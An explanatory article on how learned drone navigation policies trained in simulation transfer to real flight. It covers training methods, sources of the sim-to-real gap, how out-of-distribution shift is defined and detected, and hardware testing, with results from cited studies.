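# Moving a learned drone navigation policy from simulation to real flight, and deciding whether the shift counts as out of distribution

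## How a drone learns to navigate in simulation

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors that steers by changing how fast each one spins. More thrust on one side tilts the body, and the tilted thrust pulls the aircraft sideways or forwards. To navigate on its own, it has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Conventional software splits this job among modules that estimate the drone's position, map the obstacles, plan a path, and turn the path into motor commands. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that every module adds delay and that errors in one spread to the next.

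Many research groups now replace some or all of the chain with a policy, which is a learned function (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into flight commands. These policies commonly learn in a simulator before they control a real drone. Whoever clears such a drone for flight needs to know how the policy learned and how much of its performance in simulation carries over to real flight.

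### What the policy takes in and puts out

A navigation policy usually receives a picture of what lies ahead, information about the drone's motion, and a goal. The picture is often a depth image, in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface instead of a colour. The policy in *DeRep* (Jin and Shimada, 2026) uses depth images of only 60 by 80 pixels, with a range of five metres. It combines the latest image with the drone's state and the direction of the goal, and outputs a velocity twenty times a second. Separate control software then makes the drone fly at that velocity.

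Other policies command the aircraft more directly. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Lee, Rathod and colleagues, 2025) also starts from depth images, but its network outputs a thrust and a heading. The policy in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza, 2026) gives even more direct commands. It receives the current colour image, a photograph taken from its goal, and its own previous command. Fifty times a second, it outputs the total thrust and the rates at which the body should rotate about its three axes. One colour image doesn't show the drone's speed or the true size of anything in view, so the network keeps a memory of earlier images and infers the motion from the sequence.

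At the other extreme, a policy may only choose among motion primitives, which are short manoeuvres fixed in advance, such as a gentle left turn. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021), a network takes a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels and scores each primitive in a set recorded from the real drone, which then flies one of them. A large library of primitives can take up too much memory. In *Neural-Primitive* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues roughly estimate that a library covering every starting velocity up to 3 m/s and acceleration up to 3 m/s², in steps of 0.1, would need far more than 1,000 gigabytes. They instead generated new candidate manoeuvres at each step in simulation, discarded those that would hit something, kept the one that best approached the target, and trained a network of less than 1.5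 megabytes to reproduce the choice.

The kind of command a policy gives determines how much of the physics it has to get right. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about simulators in which the policy only requests an acceleration. These simulators assume that a lower-level controller can deliver the requested acceleration, so training leaves out part of the difficulty of real flight.

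### Why the training happens in simulation

A policy learning from scratch crashes constantly, and on hardware each crash can wreck the frame, the sensors and the onboard computer. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017) describes a hobby drone that hit objects more than 11,500 times to collect examples of what to avoid. In a simulator, a policy can learn from crashes without damaging anything. The method in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) is designed around this fact and requires only the finished policy to be safe.

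Simulation is also fast. In the first of their four training stages, Nascivera and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated drones in parallel and collected about 490 million control steps, or about 114 days of continuous flight at fifty steps a second. Schuck and colleagues report a peak of roughly 900 million physics steps per second on one consumer graphics card. To demonstrate this speed, they threw a real drone into the air, trained a recovery policy from scratch in 0.37 seconds, and used it to stabilize the drone before it reached the ground. A simulator also provides information that no real drone has, such as the exact position of every obstacle. Researchers use this "privileged information" to guide training, then withhold it from the finished policy.

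Three training methods dominate, and many systems combine them.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so as to collect more reward in total (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*). Nascivera and colleagues, for example, reward their simulated drone for progress towards the goal and penalise it five times as heavily for moving the same distance away. The drone also gains 10 points for arriving, loses 20 for failing, and loses a little for each moment that passes. The learning algorithm usually has no access to the simulator's equations, so it needs many attempts to estimate which changes would raise the total reward.

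**Imitation learning** trains the policy to copy an expert. In *PILOT* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the expert is a planning program that solves an optimisation problem at every step and knows where all the obstacles are. The policy receives only recent depth images, its own velocities and the goal, and learns to predict the path the expert would take. But small mistakes carry the drone into positions that the expert never demonstrated, where the policy makes larger mistakes. A common remedy is to let the policy fly and have the expert show what it would do in the situations that arise. Nascivera and colleagues do this, with the expert in control about half the time at first and not at all after 1,000 rounds of training.

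**Differentiable simulation** uses a simulator that can compute derivatives as well as the drone's motion. It calculates the next position from the current position, velocity and thrust, and also how much a slightly larger thrust would have changed that position. Chaining these derivatives over a whole flight shows how each network weight affects the final result, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024) introduced a vision-based policy trained this way for agile flight, and Lee and colleagues extended the method to large obstacles such as walls. They note that even a single simulated flight yields a usable correction. The method needs quantities that change smoothly, so designers penalise closeness to obstacles and speed of approach instead of the crash itself, which is sudden and has no useful derivative.

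These methods are hard to rank in general. Jin and Shimada trained policies by reinforcement learning and by imitation on top of the same image-processing network. In simulation, the reinforcement learning policies reached the goal without a collision in 84% of flights, against 38% for the imitation policies. But the imitation policies had only about 1,500 expert flights to learn from, and the expert had a full map and a wider view than they did. The result is therefore better evidence about that set-up than about imitation in general.

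### From the simulator to a real drone

Zero-shot transfer means flying a simulation-trained policy on hardware with no further training, and it now works often enough to be routine in research. Lee and colleagues flew their policy outdoors, by day and by night, for 20 flights and 589 metres at up to 4 m/s without a collision. Nascivera and colleagues report success in 21 of 25 real flights in an indoor space that was new to the policy. That 84% is close to the 82.3% they measured over 1,000 simulated flights, but with only 25 real flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

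The sim-to-real gap here means all the differences between the training simulator and the real drone in its surroundings, from sensor noise to falling battery voltage. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this the "reality gap" and argue that no simulator can be perfect because all simulators rely on approximations. They distinguish it from the "performance gap", which is the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in reality. People often confuse the two, and Da and colleagues use "sim-to-real gap" for the difference in results, so the term's meaning varies between papers. A policy that tolerates the differences can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, so successful transfer does not show that the simulator was accurate. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting a simulator error, then fail in flight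 because of a seemingly minor discrepancy.

How much a real flight tests also depends on where the drone's information comes from. State estimation is the task of working out the drone's own position, speed and attitude (the way it is tilted and turned) from its sensors. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid most of this work with motion capture, in which fixed cameras track the positions of marked objects. Jin and Shimada did so in their real flights, where the drone carried its depth camera but got its state from motion capture. The policy of Tan and colleagues receives the exact position and radius of each obstacle as well as the drone's state, and the physical obstacles in the photographed flight stand in for virtual cylinders. Both teams fairly describe their flights as zero-shot transfer, but the flights of Tan and colleagues do not test whether a policy can cope with a real camera.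 The policy of Nascivera and colleagues had no state estimate, so it had to rely on its camera images.

### Two distributions and an expected cost

The notation of Farid and colleagues allows a more exact comparison of simulated and real flight. They call the conditions of one flight, such as the arrangement of obstacles and any wind, an environment, E. Training environments come from a probability distribution, D. In their drone experiment, D is a procedure for placing cylinders at random, and each run gives a new obstacle course. The environments the drone meets after training come from a second distribution, D′. For real flights, nobody can write down D′, and the only data available are a handful of flights drawn from it.

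Strictly, an environment in this sense covers only what is external to the robot. When D′ stands for real flight, it must also cover quirks of the real drone, such as a noisy camera or a slow motor, because these differ from the simulator and affect the outcome.

Each flight receives a cost between 0 and 1, written C_E(π), where π is the policy and 0 is best. Farid and colleagues compute it from the smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle. With a threshold of 500 mm, a flight that never comes closer than that costs 0, one that passes at 400 mm costs 0.2, one that passes at 100 mm costs 0.8, and a collision costs 1. The expected cost is the average over all the environments that a distribution could produce, each weighted by its probability:

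C_D(π) = the expected value of C_E(π) when E comes from D

C_D′(π) = the expected value of C_E(π) when E comes from D′

Neither number can be observed directly, but each can be estimated by averaging the cost over a set of flights. Suppose that a drone makes ten real flights, keeps well clear of everything in seven, and passes obstacles at 400, 250 and 100 mm in the other three. Those three flights have costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest have a cost of 0, so the average is 0.15. This is only a rough estimate of C_D′(π) because there are so few flights. The simulator can provide thousands of flights for estimating C_D(π). Farid and colleagues used 20,000 environments in training.

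### Out of distribution, in the literal sense

Farid and colleagues describe a robot as operating out of distribution (OOD) when its environments come from a different distribution than its training environments did, which means D′ differs from D in the notation above. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states the same idea as a statistical test on a single observation x. The null hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. A detector computes a score from x and rejects the null hypothesis when the score falls below a threshold.

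This definition is based on where the data came from, so a real flight is OOD even if the corridor produces a depth image that the simulator could easily have produced. The definition also doesn't mention harm. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that OOD has other meanings, and the choice among them matters a great deal.

Any detector can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is silence when something is. Take 100 flights, 10 of them in dangerous conditions, and a detector that flags 15. If 8 of the flagged flights are among the dangerous ones, the count looks like this:

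| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The false positive rate is 7 out of 90 harmless flights, or about 8%. The false negative rate is 2 out of 10 dangerous flights, or 20%. Although the false positive rate is low, nearly half of the alarms (7 of 15) are false because harmless flights are much more common than dangerous ones. Which error is worse depends on the job. A needless landing during a survey of an empty field wastes a few minutes, while a missed warning near people could lead to an injury.

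In the table, the detector's task is to find dangerous flights. If its task were instead to find flights that are literally out of distribution (OOD), and all 100 flights were real ones by a policy trained only in simulation, then all 100 would qualify. The 15 alarms would all be correct, and the 85 unflagged flights would all be false negatives. A detector that raised the alarm on every flight would score perfectly but have no practical value. Real flight is never drawn from the simulator's distribution, so we need to know when that difference should worry us.

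## Where the gap comes from and how training narrows it

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the gap between simulation and reality into dynamics, perception, actuation (the motors and their electronics) and system design. For autonomous drone navigation, a slightly different division into five sources is more practical: dynamics and motors, delay, sensor images, state estimation, and surroundings unlike the training scenes. Each of these tends to cause a different kind of problem in flight and needs different remedies.

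Aljalbout and colleagues also define how large the gap is. For the dynamics, take a state and a command that occur on the real robot. The simulator gives one distribution of next states, and reality gives another. A divergence D expresses how far apart the two are, and the dynamics gap is its average:

G_dyn = the expected value of D(simulated next state, real next state), over the states and commands that occur in real operation

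The perception gap is the same kind of average, with sensor readings in place of next states. The average covers only what the real robot does, so a simulator's errors in upside-down flight don't widen the gap as long as the drone stays upright. The gap therefore depends on the policy as well as on the simulator. A policy that flies twice as fast meets stronger drag and steeper tilts, where the usual approximations are less accurate. The same drone and simulator can have a small gap for a cautious policy and a large gap for an aggressive one.

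### Why small errors grow

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a flying policy's mistakes affect its next input, because each command moves the drone and the new position determines the next image.

A simple model shows what can happen. Let e_t be the drone's sideways error at control step t. Suppose that the mismatch between simulator and reality adds a small amount b at every step, and that the policy and the physics together multiply the existing error by a factor a:

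e_(t+1) = a × e_t + b

If the policy corrects its errors, a is below 1 and the error settles at b / (1 − a). With b at 1 cm and a at 0.9, it settles at 10 cm, which is harmless in most places. If a is even slightly above 1, the error keeps growing. With a at 1.05 and b still at 1 cm, the error reaches 33 cm after 20 steps and more than 2 m after 50, which is one second of flight at 50 actions per second.

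On a real drone, *a* isn't constant. As in imitation learning, the policy corrects errors less well in situations its training didn't cover, so *a* can rise there and the drone drifts even further from its training conditions. A modest mismatch can therefore be harmless for most of a flight and then end it within a second.

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, recorded this kind of error growth on a real quadrotor. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what the drone's sensors will show after each command. They then withheld the state and the depth images for five seconds at a time and let the policy act on the predictions. The predictions got worse through each interval and recovered when real readings returned. With these regular corrections, the drone completed a 24.7 m mission, flying without those readings for 66% of the time and 76% of the distance.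 Feedback keeps modest errors from accumulating, so a fault that corrupts or delays the feedback can do more harm than an equally large fault in the physics.

### Dynamics and motors

Simulators commonly assume that a drone's frame is perfectly rigid and that its motors deliver the requested force at once. On a real drone, the frame bends and vibrates, the motors need time to change speed, and the available thrust drops with the battery voltage. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include the battery, because its voltage depends on the momentary load, the temperature and the battery's age. In flight, these errors can make the drone sink, overshoot its target, or accelerate less than the policy requires.

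Lee and colleagues encountered this gap with a policy that turns depth images into a thrust and a heading. They converted the commanded thrust into rotor speeds using test-bench measurements, which don't capture the voltage drop or the disturbed airflow around the frame. In flight, the drone needed a command of about 1.15 g to hover instead of 1 g. A policy trained with ordinary gravity commanded exactly 1 g, so the drone lost height as soon as the policy took control.

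Their remedy was to change the strength of gravity from one simulated flight to the next. In the simulator, the drone's vertical acceleration in level flight is the thrust command t minus gravity. On the real drone only t / 1.15 arrives, so hovering requires

t / 1.15 = 9.81, which gives t = 11.3 m/s²

A simulated drone with full thrust in a gravity of 11.3 m/s² needs the same command as a drone with a weak battery in normal gravity. Lee and colleagues drew gravity from a normal distribution with a mean of 9.81 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so values near 11.3, about one standard deviation above the mean, came up often. The policy never receives the value of gravity, so it can do well only by responding to its own velocity and adding thrust when it sinks. The same response works against a weak battery. In a hover test, the policy trained this way raised its thrust to as much as 1.3 g,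 gained height and held the goal position. The substitution is exact only in level flight. In a banked turn, weak thrust also reduces the sideways acceleration, and extra gravity doesn't reproduce that.

Varying gravity is one example of domain randomization, in which the simulator's settings change during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Drone navigation was among the first uses of the method in robotics. Sadeghi and Levine's *CAD2RL* (2017) trained a network in simulation to choose a direction of flight from a single camera image. A hand-tuned controller then flew the drone in that direction, so the network did not have to handle most of the physics. Molchanov, Chen and colleagues' *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) trained a network to command the four motors directly, without such a controller.

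Their program randomizes the drone before each simulated flight. It draws a width between 5 and 20 cm and scales the other parts to fit. It also draws a density for each component, which fixes the mass and the resistance to rotation, and a time of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the motors to reach a new speed. The drone flies for seven seconds with these values, which the policy never receives. After every 40 flights, the learning algorithm changes the network to lower its average cost over all of them. A network that does well on this average can't depend on any one set of values. In a milder version, the program varies the parameters by 10, 20 or 30% around estimates for one real drone, the 33 g Crazyflie.

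Molchanov and colleagues flew the resulting policies around a figure-eight course on three real drones of different sizes. The table gives the average distance from the target path in metres.

| Training | 33 g drone | 73 g drone | 124 g drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model of the 33 g drone | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Varied by 10% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Varied by 20% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Varied by 30% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
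| Fully random | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Conventional controller, hand-tuned | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Randomization helped most on the heaviest drone, which differed most from the fixed model, and did not help on the drone that the model described. The authors call the improvement moderate. The 0.30 in the second row fits no trend and may only reflect luck in training, since each row comes from one network that the authors picked from five training runs. The conventional controller tracked the course better than any network, but the networks recovered much better when the researchers threw the drones into the air.

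The opposite strategy is to make the simulator match one particular drone. It usually begins with system identification, fitting the numbers in the simulator's equations to measurements. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) fitted the parameters of their racing drone to data from its fast flights. To measure how unevenly its mass was distributed, they removed the propellers, threw the drone spinning through the air and used the gyroscope readings from the fall.

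Fitting a simulator's parameters can't supply a term missing from its equations, so engineers add a residual model, a learned correction to the simulator. They fly the real drone and record its commands and motion, often with motion capture. They then run the same commands in the simulator and measure how far its prediction differs from the real motion at each moment. A small network learns to predict this difference from the drone's state and command, and the simulator adds the network's output to its own result. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one such network that supplies the forces and torques missing from an aerodynamic model of fast quadrotor flight.

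Swift, described in *Nature* in 2023, applied the idea to perception. According to Bahnam and colleagues, it estimated its state from a stereo camera, motion sensors and a network that detects the gates. Its developers used motion capture to train a model of the errors that remained in these observations. In 2022 Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races, winning several heats on an indoor track and setting the fastest time, with peak speeds of around 22 m/s.

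A residual model is specific to the drone, speeds and place that produced its data. If a propeller chips or the lighting changes, the learned errors may no longer match the real ones, and the mismatch won't show up in the corrected simulator. The method also needs real flights and good measuring equipment before training is complete, so it loses some of the advantage of zero-shot transfer.

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) explains a different weakness of randomization. A policy without memory can't distinguish a strong drone from a weak one, so in a critical moment it has to choose the command that would save the weakest drone in its training range, even if the drone it is flying could do better. *RAPTOR* therefore lets the policy identify its drone.

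Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors that differed in mass, size, thrust and motor delay, and trained a separate expert for each by reinforcement learning. They then trained a single small network to imitate all 1,000 experts. The network receives the drone's position, attitude, velocity and its own last command, but no description of the aircraft, so it has to infer from the drone's responses how strongly to drive the motors. It stores the result in a memory of 16 numbers. The researchers found that a linear formula could predict the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from this memory with an R² of 0.949, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, and that the predictions improved as the flight went on.

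Without retraining, the network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. Its average error on a 5.5-second figure-eight course ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 m. On the Crazyflie, the error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained only for that drone. One larger drone flew outdoors in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s.

Nine of the ten real drones were within the training range for thrust, inertia and motor response, but several tests went outside the training conditions. Every simulated drone in training had a rigid frame and four matching propellers, and the network always received its exact state. In real flight, the policy also controlled a drone with a flexible frame and another with a mixture of two- and three-blade propellers, and all ten drones supplied estimated states. The most extreme test, in a second simulator, used a thrust-to-weight ratio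 of 12, compared with a maximum of 5 in training. The policy kept control but flew at a substantially wrong height. Its tracking became excellent when the researchers capped the ratio at 5.

RAPTOR has no camera and doesn't avoid obstacles, so these results concern the physics, the timing and the state estimates. Eschmann and colleagues had more trouble with delay than with an imprecise model of the dynamics. They conclude that the imprecise model did little to hinder the transfer, partly because engineers can measure a drone's parameters fairly easily.

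### Delay

Each reading is out of date by the time the policy receives it, because the camera must capture the image, onboard software must process it, and sometimes a radio link must transmit it. The policy's command then passes through more electronics before the motors respond. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated communication is nearly perfect. In flight, delay typically causes oscillation, because the policy corrects an error that has since shrunk, overshoots, and then corrects the overshoot too late.

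Some of the drones in the RAPTOR tests bobbed slowly up and down. On these drones the onboard filter estimated only the attitude, and the velocity came straight from the motion-capture system. Eschmann and colleagues suspected a communication delay. When they delayed the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, various kinds of drones oscillated in the same way. A plausible delay is therefore enough to cause the bobbing, though this doesn't prove that it was the cause in the real flights.

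Molchanov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. A network they trained with almost no motor delay had an average error of 0.21 m on the Crazyflie, only slightly worse than the 0.19 m of one trained with a realistic delay. But a slow motor makes a command take effect gradually, whereas a late velocity reading misleads the policy about what its last commands achieved. Late readings are especially a problem for the RAPTOR network, because it infers the drone's properties from how its commands and the changes in velocity line up in time. The network of Molchanov and colleagues had no memory and made no such inference, but late readings still affected it. When they removed a software filter that smoothed the gyroscope signal and thereby delayed it, the drone oscillated significantly less.

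Engineers can shorten a delay, compensate for it, or train with it. Lee and colleagues shortened one by giving the drone's controller a target rotation rate as well as a desired tilt. In simulation, the controller lagged by about 200 milliseconds when it tracked only tilt, long enough for a drone at 4 m/s to travel 0.8 m. With the target rotation rate, the lag became negligible.

Bahnam and colleagues compensated for the delay in their drone's sensor data. The drone reached 28 m/s, and at that speed it moves almost half a metre in the 17 milliseconds after an image is taken. Their software records when the camera took each image and uses the image to correct the estimate of where the drone was at that moment. It then replays all the motion readings that have arrived since to bring the estimate up to the present. In a software test with delays of 17 milliseconds for images and 0.5 milliseconds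 for motion readings, this reduced the position error from 0.289 m to 0.103 m.

Eschmann and colleagues propose training with random delays as a next step for RAPTOR. Such training can prepare a policy for delays within the range the designer chose, while delay compensation works only for measured delays. Neither method can recover information that hasn't arrived, so the policy can't respond to an obstacle that comes into view during the delay until the next reading arrives.

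### Sensor images

A simulator computes a depth image from exact geometry. A real stereo depth camera takes two pictures side by side and infers distance from how far each point shifts between them. This method fails on blank walls, on reflections, and where only one of the two cameras can see a surface, so the depth image has holes and false surfaces. Many simulators add simple random noise instead of reproducing these errors, but real errors depend on distance and material and cluster at the edges of objects. In flight, the drone may swerve to avoid a false surface or hit something its camera failed to register.

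Colour images are harder still, because a simulator has to reproduce lighting, texture and lens faults. Aljalbout and colleagues list using depth instead of colour as a common way to narrow the gap. In *Depth Transfer*, Yu, De Wagter and de Croon (2025) measured how much of the gap remains with depth images. They trained a policy in simulation on exact depth images, then tested it on stereo depth computed from pairs of simulated camera images. The physics stayed the same, so any difference in performance could only come from the images.

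| Depth images and processing | Flights without a collision that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Exact depth, as in training | 92.5% |
| Stereo depth, no adjustment | 40.0% |
| Stereo depth, encoder retrained to reproduce the images | 63.8% |
| Stereo depth, encoder aligned with exact depth | 77.5% |
| Stereo depth, encoder aligned, policy with memory | 81.2% |
| Stereo depth, policy trained on stereo depth from the start | 78.8% |

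The encoder in the table is a network that compresses each depth image into 64 numbers, which the policy uses instead of the image. To align the encoder, Yu and colleagues keep the policy fixed and continue training the encoder on stereo images. They train a second network, the discriminator, to classify the 64 numbers as coming from an exact image or a stereo one. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator fail while keeping enough information to reconstruct the image. As the numbers from the two kinds of image become more alike, the policy can treat a stereo image much as it would an exact one.

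Each row in the table covers 80 flights. The drop from 92.5% to 40.0% and the recovery to about 80% are far too large to be chance. The last three rows differ by at most three flights, so they don't show that alignment beats training on stereo images directly. Alignment's advantage is speed, since the policy took 18 hours to train on exact depth and about 50 on stereo depth.

For real flight, Yu and colleagues aligned the encoder with images from a real depth camera. Outdoors, the drone avoided the obstacles and reached its target with the aligned encoder, but with the original encoder it moved erratically sideways among dense obstacles and collided twice. The aligned encoder also worked in narrow indoor corridors, although the real images used to align it all came from outdoors. These are a few demonstration flights, so the simulated comparison is stronger evidence.

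The alignment remained far from complete. Yu and colleagues measured it with a separability index, the share of points whose nearest neighbour comes from the same source. The index would be about 0.5 for two perfectly mixed groups of equal size and 1 for two separate groups. Alignment lowered the index from 0.97 to 0.86 for real images, so a detector could still have told real images from simulated ones most of the time, even though the drone now flew well.

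Alignment also can't help an encoder find an obstacle, such as a wire, that leaves no trace in the stereo image. Yu and colleagues reduce the risk for thin obstacles that do leave a trace by replacing each pixel with the smallest distance in its neighbourhood, which makes every obstacle look thicker. Together with a better encoder, this raised the success rate on a separate, harder set of simulated maps from 50.4% to 71.7%.

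For colour images, a newer remedy is to build the simulated scene from photographs of a real one. In Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as a very large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until images rendered from them match the photographs. It can then render views from other nearby positions quickly enough for training. The SOUS VIDE and FalconGym projects use such scenes to train drones to fly from camera images. Researchers can still vary the drone's mass, its starting point or the image brightness in each training run.

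A reconstructed scene narrows the gap for one place at one time. It records the furniture, light and weather on the day of the photographs, and rendered views far from any photograph tend to be poor. It also reproduces only appearance. Aljalbout and colleagues treat accurate geometry and accurate physics as separate problems, and a drone can train in a visually perfect room while the simulator's motor model is wrong.

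Some teams add a few real images to the training data. Bahnam and colleagues trained their gate-detection network on 3,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones labelled by hand, and randomly changed the colours, blurred the images and added noise. Their vision system was therefore not purely zero-shot, although their controller was.

### State estimation

In simulation, a policy can receive its exact state. On a real drone, an estimator has to estimate the state, usually by combining camera images with readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of sensors for acceleration and rotation. Estimates drift, jump and sometimes fail. The drone then flies a path suited to a position it isn't in, and it can hit an obstacle that the policy would have avoided with correct information.

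The hardest public test of this part of the gap was a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, which Bahnam and colleagues entered with MonoRace. The organisers allowed one camera and an IMU and prohibited any outside positioning system. The course had 11 gates with 1.5 m openings, and the drones flew it twice. MonoRace won the time trial for autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds, and the best human time in the knockout heats was 19.14 seconds.

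Bahnam and colleagues trained a drone controller by reinforcement learning in a simplified simulator that supplied exact states and no images. For most versions, they varied nearly every physical parameter by 40 or 50%. The controller is a network with three layers of 64 units. It receives the estimated state and the position of the next gates, and it sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. In the controller's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the model and at times fell outside a 30% band around it, but the drone stayed stable. The researchers describe a trade-off between speed and reliability across their versions, and the most cautious one completed 38 of 43 flights.

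Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate. Bahnam and colleagues say this is because the simulator didn't accurately model the errors in vision-based state estimation that caused some of the real crashes. The randomization covered the physics, so the simulator could predict lap times but not how often the drone's position estimate would fail.

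The estimator failed in ways that few simulators include. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which made its readings wildly wrong. The estimate diverged within moments, and the drone crashed. The researchers fixed this by comparing the measured acceleration with the acceleration that the drone's physical model predicts. When the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the estimator uses the prediction and gives the camera more weight. One of the fast controllers crashed in two of four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it. Seven flights are too few to establish a success rate, but a recorded crash provides stronger evidence. When the researchers ran the corrected estimator on the crash data, it tracked the drone's path into the gate, which the original estimator had missed.

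Electrical interference from a badly placed cable also corrupted 8 to 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted, because its software discarded gate corners that didn't fit the expected positions. Two flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely and the other with 75% of the images corrupted.

Varying the simulated physics would not have prepared the controller for these faults. The paper identifies the separation of vision and control as a weakness, because the controller treats every estimate as exact. One way to address this is to model the estimator's errors during training, as Swift's learned observation errors make possible. Another is to do without a state estimate, as Nascivera and colleagues did, but the policy then depends more on realistic images.

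### Surroundings unlike the training scenes

Even if the simulator's physics is accurate and the drone's sensor readings have little noise or delay, the drone may fly in a place unlike any in its training. Simulated scenes tend to be tidy arrangements of simple shapes. In an unfamiliar place, the policy may fly into a dead end, turn the wrong way, or hit a kind of obstacle it never had to avoid.

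The usual remedy is to vary the layout in training, and even simple shapes can help a lot. Lee and colleagues trained a policy among spheres, cylinders and boxes, then tested it in 11 detailed simulated environments that included industrial sites and caves. It reached the goal in 86% of 1,350 flights. In a maze-like mine, most attempts failed, both with this policy and with the two they compared it with. The privileged information in their training was a map of the fastest routes to the goal. The policy doesn't have this map in flight, and it has trouble when it has to turn back and try another way. Training on more scenes of the same type wouldn't necessarily fix this.

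Zanatta and colleagues studied how much variety a policy needs in training. They trained four policies in a simulated room with five upright slabs as obstacles and changed only how the slabs were placed. One policy trained on a single layout, one on five fixed layouts, one on positions that a mathematical sequence spread evenly over the room, and one on random positions. Each policy then made 200 simulated flights in each of these four conditions and in a new one with ten randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the percentage of successful flights.

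| Training layouts | Same layout | Five layouts | Evenly spread | Fully random | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five layouts | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Fully random | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

The policy trained on one layout was nearly perfect in that layout but lost about a quarter of its success rate when the layout changed. The two policies trained on continuously varying layouts did best with ten obstacles. The five-point gap between them is small enough to be due to chance.

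All four policies then flew a real quadrotor with no further training. They all succeeded in a setting close to the simulated room. In a corridor with a different shape and a different type of obstacle, only the policy trained on a single layout failed. The corridor was outside the training distribution of all four policies, so knowing that wouldn't have been enough to predict which one would fail.

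The simulated test with ten obstacles couldn't have predicted the real outcome either. The policies trained on one layout and on five scored almost the same there, 54.5 and 55.5%, yet only one of them got through the corridor. Their scores on the random layouts, 75 and 90%, came closer to the real outcome. Adding obstacles tests how a policy copes with crowding, while moving them tests whether it has memorised a route. Success in the corridor seems to have depended more on not having memorised a route.

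## Flying a real drone on synthetic images and motion-capture positions

When a drone crashes on its first real flight, one or more of the five parts of the sim-to-real gap may be responsible. Engineers can narrow down the cause with a vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which the real drone flies in a motion-capture room while a program computes what its camera would see in a virtual scene, and the policy steers by those images. Many papers call this test hardware-in-the-loop, an older name that also covers set-ups with real electronics and simulated flight.

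### The loop, step by step

The test repeats six steps many times a second:

1. Motion-capture cameras around the room locate the drone and measure how it is tilted and turned.
2. Software places a virtual camera at the matching point in the virtual scene. The camera has a fixed place on the drone's frame, so the same shift and rotation from the drone's centre always gives its position.
3. A renderer computes the colour or depth image from that point.
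4. The policy receives the image and any other inputs it needs, such as speed and tilt.
5. The policy's command goes to the flight controller on the drone, which drives the real motors.
6. The drone moves, and the cameras locate it again.

Mistakes can therefore grow as they do in ordinary flight, which would not happen if engineers only replayed recorded images to the policy.

The tracking has to be accurate, because an error in the drone's measured direction shifts the whole image. If the measured heading is off by one degree, a pole 4 m ahead appears 7 cm from where it should be. *Agilicious* (Foehn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source quadrotor flown in a 30 by 30 by 8 m room, where 36 cameras measure its position and attitude 400 times a second.

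### Virtual obstacles and real ones

In the simpler version of the test, the drone flies in an empty room and the obstacles exist only in the renderer. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this version in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* for a drone that has to tilt sharply to fit through a narrow opening. The drone is 38 cm wide and 10 cm high, and the opening is 60 by 20 cm, which leaves 5 cm of clearance on each side in the narrow direction. The researchers generated images of the opening from the drone's tracked position, then used the recorded flight data to determine whether the drone would have hit the frame.

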